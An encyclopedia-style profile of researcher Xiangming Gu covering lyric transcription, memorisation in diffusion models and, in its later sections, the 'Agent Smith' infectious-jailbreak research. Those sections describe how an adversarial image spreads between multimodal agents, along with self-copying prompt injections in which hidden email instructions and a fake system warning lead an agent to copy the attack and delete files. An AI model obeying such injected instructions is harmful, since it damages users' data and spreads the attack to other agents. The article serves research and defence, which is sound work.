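# Xiangming Gu: doctoral research at the National University of Singapore and work with Sea AI Lab

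## Education, supervisors and laboratories

Xiangming Gu is a machine-learning researcher who began a doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS) in 2021 and spent more than two years of it as an intern at Sea AI Lab, a corporate laboratory also in Singapore. His best-known work is on the safety of AI agents, which are language models that have a memory and can act, for example by sending messages to one another. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million such agents chatting in pairs. A doctored image placed in one agent's memory reached almost all the others within about thirty rounds of chat.

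Gu moved from computer vision to research on singing, and his first publications were about automatically transcribing song lyrics.

### Tsinghua University, 2017 to 2021

Gu earned two bachelor's degrees, in electronic engineering and finance, from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2021. According to a January 2026 version of his homepage, he studied there from August 2017 to June 2021, and Jiansheng Chen supervised his research in computer vision. Chen had joined Tsinghua's Department of Electronic Engineering in 2009. He worked mostly on recognizing faces, fingerprints and palm prints, according to an old staff profile, Tsinghua University's *Jiansheng Chen*. He has since become a professor at the University of Science and Technology Beijing, where he heads the computer science department, according to USTB's *Chenjiansheng* (2022).

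The selected papers on Gu's site begin only in 2022, so what he did at Tsinghua shows mainly in the job he got when he arrived in Singapore. His new group was filming singers' mouths to help a computer make out the lyrics, and it needed somebody who could handle the video. Gu used his expertise in computer vision to do it, according to NUS School of Computing's *Mining the marvellous richness of the human singing voice* (2023). (That article has his name as Gu Xiangming, with the family name first. His papers have Xiangming Gu.)

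### Which part of NUS?

Gu started at NUS in August 2021 on a President's Graduate Fellowship. His affiliation within the university is not entirely clear, because his papers list different ones. *MM-ALT* (Gu, Ou and colleagues, 2022), which presents a lyric transcription system, lists Gu under the Integrative Sciences and Engineering Programme (ISEP) of the NUS Graduate School and his three co-authors under the School of Computing. *Transfer Learning of wav2vec 2.0 for Automatic Lyric Transcription* (Ou, Gu and Wang, 2022) lists all three under the School of Computing. *Elucidate Gender Fairness in Singing Voice Transcription* (Gu, Zeng and Wang, 2023) lists both students, Gu and Zeng, under ISEP.

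These addresses are compatible because ISEP is a cross-faculty doctoral programme whose students can choose affiliated thesis advisors from any faculty, including Computing, according to NUS's brochure. Gu's supervisor, Ye Wang, belongs to the Department of Computer Science and is also affiliated with ISEP, according to NUS's *Ye Wang*, a short biography for a series of talks. Gu could therefore be enrolled through ISEP and work in Computing. The programme also offers scholarships for a "direct PhD", according to NUS's *About ISEP*, which fits Gu's move from two bachelor's degrees straight into a doctorate.

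The title of Gu's degree is unclear. The NUS bulletin for his year of entry lists the ISEP degree as a doctorate in Integrative Sciences and Engineering, but his homepage in January 2026 described him as a candidate in Computer Science. He may have transferred, or he may just have been naming his field. His later papers list only "National University of Singapore", so they don't settle the question.

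Gu's awards do not settle the question of his affiliation either. He won the Research Achievement Award in 2022 and 2025, and the Dean's Graduate Research Excellence Award in 2024. Both appear to be School of Computing awards, judging by their labels on a research group's page. But he was still listing ISEP as his affiliation in 2022, so the School evidently did not restrict its awards to students who listed the School as theirs. He also lists a Research Incentive Award from NUS for 2023.

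### Ye Wang and the Sound and Music Computing Lab

Wang trained as a telecommunications engineer. According to *Wang Ye*, his official NUS School of Computing profile, he worked at Nokia's research centre in Tampere, Finland, from 1994 to 2002, finished a doctorate in the same city, and moved to NUS in 2002. His early research topics included streaming audio that survives transmission errors and processing media without draining a battery. He then moved to music, and later to how music can help people. His more recent projects include systems that use rhythm to help patients retrain their walking and systems that support second-language learners.

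Much of this work involves song lyrics. In 2004 Wang and his students built LyricAlly, a program that matched written lyrics to the right moments in a recording. Wang told the NUS School of Computing that the singing voice probably became a main topic for his group because he loves to sing.

The NUS Sound and Music Computing Lab works on music information retrieval, the extraction of information such as words, notes and chords from recordings, for use in education and health. Gu's background in images was useful there. He worked with a violinist and a linguist on the 2022 lyric project, which won the top paper award at that year's ACM Multimedia conference.

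Gu was also a teaching assistant for five NUS courses between 2022 and 2024, starting with computer vision and ending with Wang's course on sound and music computing.

### The internship at Sea AI Lab, 2023 to 2025

Sea AI Lab is the research arm of Sea Limited, the Singapore company behind the online marketplace Shopee and the games business Garena. Gu lists a 26-month internship there, from March 2023 to April 2025, nearly half the four and a half years he gives for his doctorate. He worked on generative models, which produce new text or images, and on agents built from them.

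Tianyu Pang and Chao Du mentored him. Pang's name is on all of Gu's main papers from the lab, and he led the Agent Smith project. Du was a corresponding author on the first of those papers, a study of when image generators copy their training data. (The corresponding authors are the people who answer for a paper after publication, and in machine learning they have often supervised the work.)

Gu also names Qian Liu and Min Lin as close collaborators. Liu works on how to train language models. He was a corresponding author of SkyLadder, a 2025 paper that Gu co-wrote, on changing the length of text a model processes at once over the course of training. Lin co-wrote all three of the main internship papers and is listed last on two of them, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. His interests seem wide. NUS (2025), the programme for a research day, lists a Min Lin, probably the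 same man, as co-author of a method for computing the derivatives in differential equations more efficiently.

A student can hold a full-time doctoral place and a two-year company internship at once mostly because a doctorate in this field consists of research papers, and a paper written at a company can count towards the thesis. The student stays enrolled and the university supervisor stays involved, while the company provides the project and the day-to-day mentors. Gu continued to work as an NUS teaching assistant in 2023 and 2024, during his time at Sea AI Lab, and kept publishing on singing. The paper on gender fairness came out in October 2023, seven months into the internship. It lists only NUS addresses and doesn't mention the company.

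*Agent Smith*, one of the papers from the internship, lists Gu under both Sea AI Lab and NUS, and states in a footnote that he and Xiaosen Zheng, of Singapore Management University, did the work as interns. The three corresponding authors are Pang for Sea AI Lab, Wang for NUS and Jing Jiang for Singapore Management University. Gu, Zheng and Pang declared equal contributions and rolled dice for the order of their names, so Gu's position as first author has little significance.

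The other two papers list Gu's affiliation slightly differently. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) lists only NUS, with his university email address, and mentions the internship in a footnote. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists both affiliations and a company email address. Wang is a corresponding author on both papers, as he is on *Agent Smith*, although none of the three is about music. His role gives some indication of how NUS and Sea AI Lab shared responsibility, but not of how they divided the supervision from week to week.

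The laboratories remained connected after the internship ended. Wang's group lists a 2026 paper on video reasoning that he wrote with Pang and Du but not Gu.

### Technical background

All the systems in Gu's papers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, researchers feed it examples, compute how wrong its output is (the "loss"), and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. They repeat this many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of each shift.

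Examples with human-written answers are expensive, so models are usually pre-trained on a large amount of raw data without such answers, then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Ou, Gu and Wang started from wav2vec 2.0, a speech model whose developers had pre-trained it to identify hidden stretches of unlabelled speech and then fine-tuned it on speech with transcripts. They trained it further on singing, which is called transfer learning. They set the learning rate for the speech model at one thirtieth of the rate for the new layers they had added on top, so that it would not lose what it had learned from speech.

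For a language model the raw data is text. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In symbols, if the tokens are $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, pre-training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Nearly all current language models do this with a design called the transformer. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block has two parts. One is a small network that processes every token separately. The other is attention, the step that decides how much each token draws on each earlier token. From every token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$ to get a score for how relevant $j$ is to $i$. A function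 called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. Token $i$ receives the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight $a_{ij}$. A block does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to one, so the full weight must be distributed among the tokens even when no earlier token is relevant. Gu's later work on attention starts from that fact.

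A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input. Gu and colleagues' lyric system used sound, video of the singer's lips, and readings from a motion sensor in an earbud. The agents in *Agent Smith* run on LLaVA-1.5, which takes text and an image and produces text.

Gu and colleagues turned such a model into an agent by adding a record of its recent chats, an album of recent images, and a retrieval module that picks an image from the album to suit the planned topic of conversation. This memory affects safety because content an agent receives in one conversation can reappear in another.

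Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model behave in ways its safety training was meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks are prompts written by hand, and others come from automated searches. With a multimodal model, the input can also be an image whose pixels the attacker has adjusted by computation until the model misbehaves. An ordinary jailbreak affects only the model that receives it, but an infectious jailbreak spreads between agents through their ordinary exchanges. An attacker who wants to corrupt a thousand agents then has to reach only one of them.

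## Transcribing singing with Ye Wang, 2021 to 2024

Gu began his research at NUS with Ye Wang, working first on automatic lyric transcription, which uses computers to turn recorded singing into written words, and then on transcribing the notes as well.

### Why singing is harder than speech

Singers hold vowels far longer than speakers do, and often stretch one syllable over several notes. They also give up some word stress and clear articulation for the melody. Accompaniment also makes singing harder to transcribe. Wang told NUS School of Computing that voice and accompaniment are like rice and sand, easy to mix and very hard to separate. Gu and colleagues cite a type of recogniser with an error rate of 8.7% on speech and 19.60% on a singing task of similar scale.

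The other problem is a shortage of labelled singing data. LibriSpeech, a standard collection of transcribed English speech, has 960 hours, according to *Automatic Lyric Transcription and Automatic Music Transcription from Multimodal Singing* (Gu, Ou and colleagues, 2024). DSing, a widely used collection of karaoke singing, has about 150, and the largest collection with hand-labelled notes has about 30. Labelling songs takes time and musical training, and copyright limits what researchers can share.

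The usual measure of success is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the system got wrong (substitutions), $D$ the number it missed (deletions), $I$ the number it added (insertions), and $N$ the number of words sung. A lower rate is better. In one example from Gu and colleagues' recordings, their system transcribed the six-word line "Son of god love's pure light" from sound alone as "The son of god loves pure life". "The" is an insertion, and "loves" and "life" are substitutions, so the rate is 3/6, or 50%. "Loves" counts as a full error even though it is only missing an apostrophe.

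The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. *CMI-Bench* (2025), a test of music models, records 115.7% for a model that sometimes repeated a sung word without stopping.

### Borrowing from speech: wav2vec 2.0

Gu and Longshen Ou shared first authorship of the transfer-learning paper, which appeared at a music retrieval conference in Bengaluru in December 2022. They proposed using speech to make up for the shortage of singing data, since people speak and sing with the same vocal organs and the same words.

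They started from wav2vec 2.0, pre-trained on unlabelled speech and fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. It converts a recording into about 49 frames per second, each a list of 1,024 numbers. To train it on singing, Gu and Ou gave it a new output stage that combines three scores.

One comes from a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which gives every frame a letter or a blank, then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks. A vowel that lasts two seconds covers about a hundred frames, and they can all collapse into one letter. But CTC chooses each frame's letter independently of the others. The researchers therefore added a decoder that writes one letter at a time, taking into account the letters already written, and a language model trained on lyrics, which scores how plausible the text is. The system searches for the text $w$ with the highest total:

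$$\lambda_b \log p_{\text{CTC}}(w) + (1-\lambda_b) \log p_{\text{decoder}}(w) + \lambda_c \log p_{\text{LM}}(w)$$

The two $\lambda$ values set how much each score counts. On the DSing test set, CTC alone had an error rate of 20.99%. The decoder lowered it to 16.95%, and the language model to 12.99%.

| Test set | Best earlier system | Ou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DSing | 14.96% | 12.99% |
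| DALI | 42.11% | 30.85% |
| Jamendo | 34.94% | 33.13% |
| Hansen | 36.78% | 18.71% |
| Mauch | 37.33% | 28.48% |

The new system did best on all five, but the comparison is skewed in its favor on the last four, where Ou and colleagues first cut the songs into separate lines and the best earlier system worked on uncut songs. DSing is the fairer test, and the gain there was about two points.

The experiments on training data are more convincing. When the researchers trained the same network on singing only, its error rate on DSing was 39.13%. Pre-training on unlabelled speech reduced that to 14.58%, and fine-tuning on transcribed speech reduced it further to 12.99%. Most of the improvement therefore came from untranscribed speech. With 10 hours of singing, the system's error rate was 14.84%, slightly lower than that of the best earlier system, which used 149 hours.

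### MM-ALT: adding lips and an earbud

The group had presented MM-ALT, its system that uses lip video and an earbud's motion sensor, two months earlier. The sensor could help because singers move their heads in time with the music and their jaws with the words.

No suitable recordings existed, so the researchers made their own dataset, N20EM. They recruited 17 men and 13 women from a local university, with abilities from untrained to amateur, and recorded them in a soundproof studio. The singers chose from 20 songs and heard the backing track through a headset, so the microphone picked up only the voice. The dataset contains 5 hours 23 minutes of singing in 5,116 utterances, mostly single lines. The researchers split these by song, so no song in the test set also appeared in training.

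The system has a separate encoder for each input:

- For sound, it uses wav2vec 2.0.
- For video, it uses AV-HuBERT, a lip-reading model that its developers had pre-trained on footage of people speaking.
- For motion, it uses a small network that the researchers first trained on an easier task, deciding whether the wearer was singing at a given moment. It was right 74.36% of the time. Motion carries too little information to learn words from directly.

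The system then brings the three streams to the same frame rate and combines them by a form of attention that the researchers call residual cross attention. In the block for sound, the keys and values come from the sound features $f_a$. One set of queries also comes from the sound, which is ordinary self-attention (SA). Two more sets come from the video features $f_v$ and the motion features $f_m$, which is cross-attention (CA). The block adds the results to the original sound features and rescales the sum (LN):

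$$f' = \text{LN}\big(f_a + \text{SA}(f_a) + \text{CA}(f_a, f_v) + \text{CA}(f_a, f_m)\big)$$

A small network then processes each frame of $f'$. The video and motion blocks do the same for their own features, and the system adds the three outputs. The extra queries are meant to pick up connections between moments of sound that the sound features alone would miss. This cross-attention helped a little, lowering the error rate under the loudest accompaniment from 66.93% to 63.92%.

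An output stage like the one in the transfer-learning paper turns the combined features into words, letter by letter.

To test the system against noise, Gu and colleagues mixed each song's accompaniment back in at several volumes. At −10 decibels (dB) the accompaniment has ten times the power of the voice, and at 0 dB they are equal. These are the word error rates on the test set:

| Voice relative to accompaniment | Sound only | Sound and video | Sound, video and motion |
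|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 90.96% | 64.83% | 63.92% |
| −5 dB | 63.02% | 54.68% | 54.68% |
| 0 dB | 35.70% | 34.42% | 34.44% |
| 5 dB | 22.19% | 22.38% | 22.89% |
| 10 dB | 17.41% | 17.41% | 17.03% |
| No accompaniment | 13.00% | 12.81% | 12.71% |

At −10 dB, the full system's word error rate was 27.04 points lower than with sound alone. NUS rounds the two rates to 64% and 91%, so the full system still made nearly two errors for every three words. Nearly all of the improvement came from the video. The earbud improved the average over the six conditions by only 0.15 points. Lip video without sound had an error rate of 68.45%, so at −10 dB the full system was probably doing little more than lip-reading.

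For singing without accompaniment, more training data helped much more than the camera and earbud. Adding the DSing recordings to the training data lowered the error rate from 19.68% to 13.00%. Using the camera and earbud together then lowered it to 12.71%, the best score on the dataset.

The small studio dataset also leaves a lot untested. The singers faced a camera and a ring light, kept their bodies still, and sang songs chosen partly for being easy to learn. A performer on stage may turn away or hold a microphone in front of their mouth, and most recordings that people want transcribed don't include a close-up of the singer's lips. The researchers used different songs for training and testing but do not mention using different singers, so the system may have been tested on faces it had trained on.

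Gu processed the videos, Ou led the work on the dataset, and Danielle Ong annotated the lyrics, according to NUS School of Computing. The paper, however, lists Gu and Ou as equal contributors. Wang recalled that his students started from scratch at the beginning of a semester and had a little over two months, and that he didn't have much hope they would finish with such results. They won the Top Paper Award at the conference in Lisbon in October 2022, which accepts fewer than one paper in five.

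### From words to notes

The 2024 journal paper extends the system to note transcription and drops the earbud. The researchers labelled the start, end and pitch of every note in 157 song recordings from the N20EM sessions, first with commercial software and then by hand. For each frame, the new system predicts whether a note starts there, whether the singer is silent, which octave the note is in, and which of the twelve pitch names it has. The researchers scored the system by F1, a percentage that falls when it misses notes or reports false ones.

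Lip video alone scored 78.62% for detecting the starts of notes, but only 8.79% when the pitch also had to be right. This makes sense because the mouth often moves when the note changes, but people can sing quite different pitches with the same mouth shape. At −10 dB, adding video to sound raised the score for note starts by more than 40 points. On lyrics, sound and video had a word error rate of 62.98% at −10 dB, slightly lower than MM-ALT's rate with sound, video and the earbud. The training procedure had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the earbud's effect, but it doesn't support using the earbud either.

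Gu and colleagues also skipped the fine-tuning on transcribed speech, suspecting that it biases the model towards words at the expense of pitch. Their own comparison supports this only weakly, since skipping that stage raised the scores on some test sets and lowered them on others. Training the new output layer by itself before adjusting the rest of the model improved the scores more consistently.

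### Do these systems work equally well for men and women?

In 2023, Gu and colleagues tested several note-transcription systems on four datasets. All of them did better on women's voices than on men's when the scoring included pitch. When notes had to have both the correct start and the correct pitch, the gap was about 3 to 4 points on a set of professional recordings, 7 to 9 on a Mandarin set called M4Singer, and up to 13 on the other two. There was no consistent gap when only starts were scored.

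The researchers propose that the systems favoured women because men and women sing in different pitch ranges. A surplus of female singing in the training data doesn't seem to be the cause, since two of the three training sets contained more male singing and systems trained on those favoured women too. One dataset also included children, whose pitches are closer to women's, and the systems scored about as well on children as on women. This suggests that pitch matters, though children's voices differ from men's in other ways too.

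To fix this, they added a second network that predicts the singer's gender from the main system's internal features. They trained the main system both to transcribe well and to make that prediction fail. They also gave the second network the notes, because pitch is a clue to gender, and a system that removed every trace of gender would lose information about pitch that it needs.

On M4Singer this cut the gap in correct starts and pitches from 8.98 points to 4.21, while the overall score fell from 61.95% to 60.67%. The test set had almost equal amounts of male and female singing, so these scores imply that the men's score rose by only about 1 point while the women's fell by between 3 and 4. Most of the narrowing therefore came from worse results on women's singing. Stronger settings reduced the gap to 0.60 points but lowered the overall score by 3.42 points. The researchers tried 16 combinations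 of settings and reported the best results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

### Lyric transcription in 2025 and 2026

All these scores are now out of date, because general audio models can transcribe whole songs with the band still playing. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives word error rates on complete English songs of 14.60% for its own model and 12.18% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. MM-ALT reached 12.71% on unaccompanied studio singing cut into short utterances. The test songs differ, so nobody can rank the systems from these numbers, but the newer task is plainly harder. The new models use no camera and rely on far more data, including about 40 million hours of automatically labelled speech in Qwen's case.

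Wang told NUS in 2023 that he ideally wanted one system to produce both lyrics and notes. In *VocalParse*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for Mandarin from Qwen's model and about 2,000 hours of songs they had labelled automatically. It writes the lyrics first, then writes them again with each word's notes after it. Without the first step, it confused words that sound alike more often, because the notes broke up the text.

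Lyric transcription is less accurate in other languages. In *Automatic Lyric Transcription for Greek Songs*, Frangiadaki, Damianos and colleagues (2026) measured an error rate of 53.6% for the largest version they tried of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They reduced it to 27.2% by training the model on Greek speech and then on Greek singing, much as Gu and Ou had done with English. Of 200 remaining errors they checked by hand, 24% were misplaced word boundaries, often where a singer had stretched a syllable. For Vietnamese songs, *VietLyrics* (2025) reports an error rate of 38.3% for the better of two existing systems.

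Models also still produce lyrics that aren't in the song. *BASS* (2026), a test of how well audio models understand music, found extra words mostly in intros and outros, where often nobody is singing, and missing words in verses. *CAST* (2026) describes a working system for captioning television. It uses Whisper throughout but also sends sung passages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to mark any words it can't make out.

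## Memorisation and infectious jailbreaks at Sea AI Lab, 2023 to 2025

In his first main paper from Sea AI Lab, Gu studied when image generators copy their training images. He wrote it with Chao Du, Tianyu Pang, Min Lin, Ye Wang, and Chongxuan Li of Renmin University. It came out in October 2023, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025.

### Why don't image generators just copy?

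A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. To train one, researchers scale a training image $x$ by $\alpha_t$ and add random noise of strength $\sigma_t$. The network receives the noisy result $z_t$ and estimates the noise, which amounts to estimating which way to move the pixels towards a clean image.

For $N$ training images, this task has an exact best answer, which Gu and colleagues write out:

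$$s^*(z_t,t)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\frac{\alpha_t x_n - z_t}{\sigma_t^2},\qquad w_n=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert \alpha_t x_n - z_t\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\lVert \alpha_t x_m - z_t\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

Each term points from the noisy image towards one training image. The weights $w_n$ add up to one, and the nearest training image gets the largest.

A simple example has two training images of one pixel each, with values 0 and 1, and a noisy pixel at 0.4 (with $\alpha_t = 1$). When the noise is strong, at $\sigma_t = 1$, the images have weights of about 52% and 48%, so the pixel moves towards a blend of the two. At $\sigma_t = 0.1$, the nearer image has 99.995% of the weight. The process therefore converges on one training image as the noise runs out, so a network that did its training task perfectly could only produce copies of its training images.

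Real image generators mostly produce new images, so they must fall short of this optimum. Gu and colleagues measured how far short by counting how many generated images were copies of training images. An image counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They trained a generator called EDM on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, and found no copies among 10,000 generated images. When they used only 1,000 of the photographs and trained ten times as long as usual, more than 90% of the generated images were copies.

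They then defined "effective model memorisation" (EMM), the largest training set that a model still mostly copies:

$$\text{EMM}_\zeta = \max\{N : \mathbb{E}[R] \ge 1-\zeta\}$$

Here $R$ is the share of generated images that are copies. The researchers set $\zeta$ to 0.1, so the EMM is the largest number of training images at which at least 90% of the output is copied. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose that threshold. They estimated the EMM by training models on sets of different sizes and interpolating.

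| Images and model | EMM, in training images |
|---|---|
| 32×32 pixels, standard model | about 1,000 |
| 16×16 pixels, standard model | just over 4,000 |
| 8×8 pixels, standard model | about 8,000 |
| 32×32 pixels, model 2.5 times as wide | about 5,000 |
| 32×32 pixels, model with six times as many blocks | 1,000 to 2,000 |

Smaller images are easier to memorise, and wider models memorise more easily. Depth had a less consistent effect, as the EMM rose when the researchers added blocks, then fell as they added more. The variety of the images made surprisingly little difference. Photographs from ten classes had nearly the same EMM as those from five.

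Many generators take a label such as "dog" along with the noise. Gu and colleagues found that these labels increased copying, and their oddest result was that random labels increased it about as much. They had suspected that the real labels increased copying by giving the model information about the images. With 5,000 training images, copying rose from about 10% with a single shared label to over 90% with 1,000 random labels. When each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs had its own label, more than 65% of the output was copied, compared with none without labels.

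Even a meaningless label can have this effect if it narrows down which training images the model must reproduce, and a unique label narrows them down to one. Captions on web photographs are often nearly unique, so the result may matter for text-to-image generators, though the experiment used tiny images and arbitrary labels.

The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on billions of images. They fine-tuned its entire main network on 400 photographs. When every caption was "a picture", 22% of the output was copied, and when the captions named the object, 47% was. With 2,000 photographs, both figures were close to zero. So even a large pre-trained model can copy a small set of photographs it is fine-tuned on, which is a privacy risk when the photographs are personal.

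### Agent Smith as an epidemic

Gu and colleagues named their 2024 paper on infectious jailbreaks after Agent Smith, the character in *The Matrix* who turns other people into copies of himself. The paper's credit note lists three equal contributors, including Pang as project leader, but gives no other detail about their roles.

In each round of the simulation, the agents form random pairs in which one asks a question and the other answers. The questioner picks an image from its album and sends it with the question, and the answerer saves the image to its own album. Albums normally hold ten images, and each new one pushes out the oldest. A harmful image spreads if questioners keep picking it, and an agent carrying it recovers when the image drops out of its album.

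Let $c$ be the share of agents carrying the image, $\beta$ the probability that a questioner who carries it infects its partner, and $\gamma$ the probability that a carrier recovers in a given round. A carrier questions a non-carrier in a fraction $c(1-c)$ of the pairs. There are half as many pairs as agents, so Gu and colleagues get

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the outbreak grows until new infections and recoveries balance, at $c = 1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. Otherwise it dies out. The factor of two appears because a carrier can infect another agent only when it is the questioner, which is half the time, but can recover in any round.

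With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the share of carriers settles at $1 - 0.2/0.6$, or two thirds, however few there were at the start. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, it falls to zero, but slowly, because these values are exactly on the threshold. The equation then reduces to $dc/dt = -0.1c^2$, so if half the agents are carriers at the start, about 8% of all agents are still carriers after 100 rounds.

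Gu and colleagues propose the threshold as a test for defences. Any defence that keeps $\beta$ at or below $2\gamma$ will eventually end the outbreak, but that may be too late if the agents can do damage in the meantime.

### How long does it take to infect a million agents?

If every contact infects and no agent recovers ($\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0$), the number of carriers at first grows like $e^{t/2}$. A thousandfold increase then takes $2\ln 1000$, or about 14 rounds, which is why the paper gives only about 14 more rounds for infecting a billion agents than for a million.

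That figure treats time as continuous, but the agents chat in separate rounds. In each round, half the carriers on average are questioners, so the number of carriers grows by a factor of at most 1.5. A thousandfold increase therefore takes at least $\ln 1000/\ln 1.5$, or about 17 rounds. The time still grows only with the logarithm of the population.

The spread in the paper's best-known result is faster than growth by a factor of 1.5 per round would allow. The paper's opening figure describes one million LLaVA-1.5 agents, one of which receives the image, with almost all infected after 27 to 31 rounds, and the project page by Gu and colleagues repeats this. At a factor of 1.5, going from one carrier to a million would take about 34 rounds even if growth never slowed, and it does slow once carriers start meeting each other.

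According to the paper's experimental section, the researchers saved computing time by putting the image into the albums of 1,024 agents at the start, roughly one in a thousand. From there, the round-by-round formula predicts that infection passes 90% in about 21 rounds and 99% in about 24. Real transmission is imperfect, so 27 to 31 rounds is plausible. Starting from a single agent would have added about 17 rounds or more. The image also spread through smaller simulations, of 256 and 1,024 agents, that the researchers did start from a single agent.

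### What sped up or slowed the spread

Most of the other experiments used 256 agents and one initial carrier. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if it produced a chosen harmful sentence word for word.

Ordinary attacks did not spread. Written instructions to pass on harmful content infected no agents, whether the researchers put the instructions in a prompt or in an image. Jailbreaking one agent per round by hand would reach at most an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds.

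More varied conversation slightly slowed the spread of the infectious image. In round 16, about 90% of agents produced the harmful sentence when the chats were short and similar, compared with 81% to 87% when the agents played more distinct characters. By round 24, the figure was about 98% or higher in both cases. Longer chat histories made little difference.

A smaller album had a larger effect, as the equation predicts, because agents lose the image sooner. With room for two images instead of ten, 44% to 56% of agents misbehaved in round 16, compared with 78% to 90%. The share still passed 90%, about six rounds later.

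Some outbreaks failed when the researchers limited how much they could alter the image. In the failures they examined, the image kept spreading but often didn't make agents produce the exact harmful sentence. Some agents produced sentences close to the target, which the strict scoring didn't count.

The researchers also had agents produce a computer command instead of a sentence, and nearly all the agents did so within 24 rounds. The command was a placeholder that only printed a message, but the same method could make an agent connected to real tools delete files.

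### The paper's warning, and its limits

Gu and colleagues warned against "reckless large-scale deployments" of agents. They pointed to plans to put agents on phones and in robots. They also pointed to assistants that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, since an attacker might hide a harmful image in an app icon. They called for a practical defence that meets their threshold and said designing one was an open and urgent question.

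These are the joint views of eight authors. Gu says his own research focuses on understanding, advancing and safely deploying generative models and agents. He presented posters on the paper at the Global Young Scientists Summit and the Singapore Alignment Workshop in 2025, and his homepage links to coverage in *WIRED*.

The simulation favoured the attacker. In most runs all the agents used the same model, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. The researchers also tried a population split evenly between two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and nearly all the agents of both kinds were infected by the end. But they had designed the image for both models, so we can't tell from this result how far it would spread among models the attacker hadn't prepared for.

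Random pairing matters even more, because it lets any agent meet any other, which makes exponential growth possible. If agents stood in a line and talked only to their neighbours, an outbreak could grow by at most two agents per round, one at each end. In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2025) identify incomplete networks and large populations as the two main obstacles to attacks of this kind. Their text-based attack did better than earlier ones against both, so a sparse network is a partial protection at best.

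### Cowpox: a cure that spreads

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a defence in the same simulated chats, with the defender controlling only a few agents. These agents use a language model to check their own answers for harmful content. When one finds some, it makes a "cure", a harmless image that the retrieval module selects over the harmful one. Other agents then retrieve the cure and pass it on, so it spreads the same way as the infection.

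With 4 protected agents out of 128, at most about 3% of agents were misbehaving in round 50, compared with between 94% and 99% without them. The checker was wrong about 15% of the time on a single check, but the defence still worked because the harmful image usually reached the protected agents more than once. An attacker who built a stronger image from the cure caused a second, smaller outbreak.

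However, the cure comes too late for most agents. At the peak, 55% to 78% of them were misbehaving, and by round 32, 84% to 92% had misbehaved at least once. That may be tolerable if the harm is an offensive sentence, but not if an agent deletes a folder. With 16 protected agents, the peak fell to about 40%. Wu and colleagues also note that the cure images can make conversations monotonous, and that they tested only one environment.

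### Self-copying text in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models could copy prompt injections into their output. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email. OpenAI found these attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to look for weaknesses so that the company could fix them before wider release (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026).

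CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest case. A user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The assistant followed them, so its reply also contained the hidden text. In another case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a reports folder and then copy the attack into a file.

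This is closer to ordinary office software than a million agents chatting about pictures is, and the models were much newer than LLaVA-1.5. But the evidence for an epidemic is weaker. Cross (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the published examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents infecting each other. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. The examples show that $\beta$ in Gu's equation can be greater than zero, but nobody has measured $\beta$ or $\gamma$ in a real network. OpenAI has added self-copying to the attacks it uses in training to make future models harder to infect.

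### How far can you trust a guard model's confidence?

Defences like Cowpox need a way to recognise harmful content. Many developers use a guard model, a language model that labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe. Gu was the third of five authors on a study of guard models led by Hongfu Liu at NUS. The study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested whether a guard model's confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 95% confident about each of 100 messages, it should be right about 95 of them. If it is right about 80, the gap is 15 points. The researchers sorted predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averaged the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

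$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

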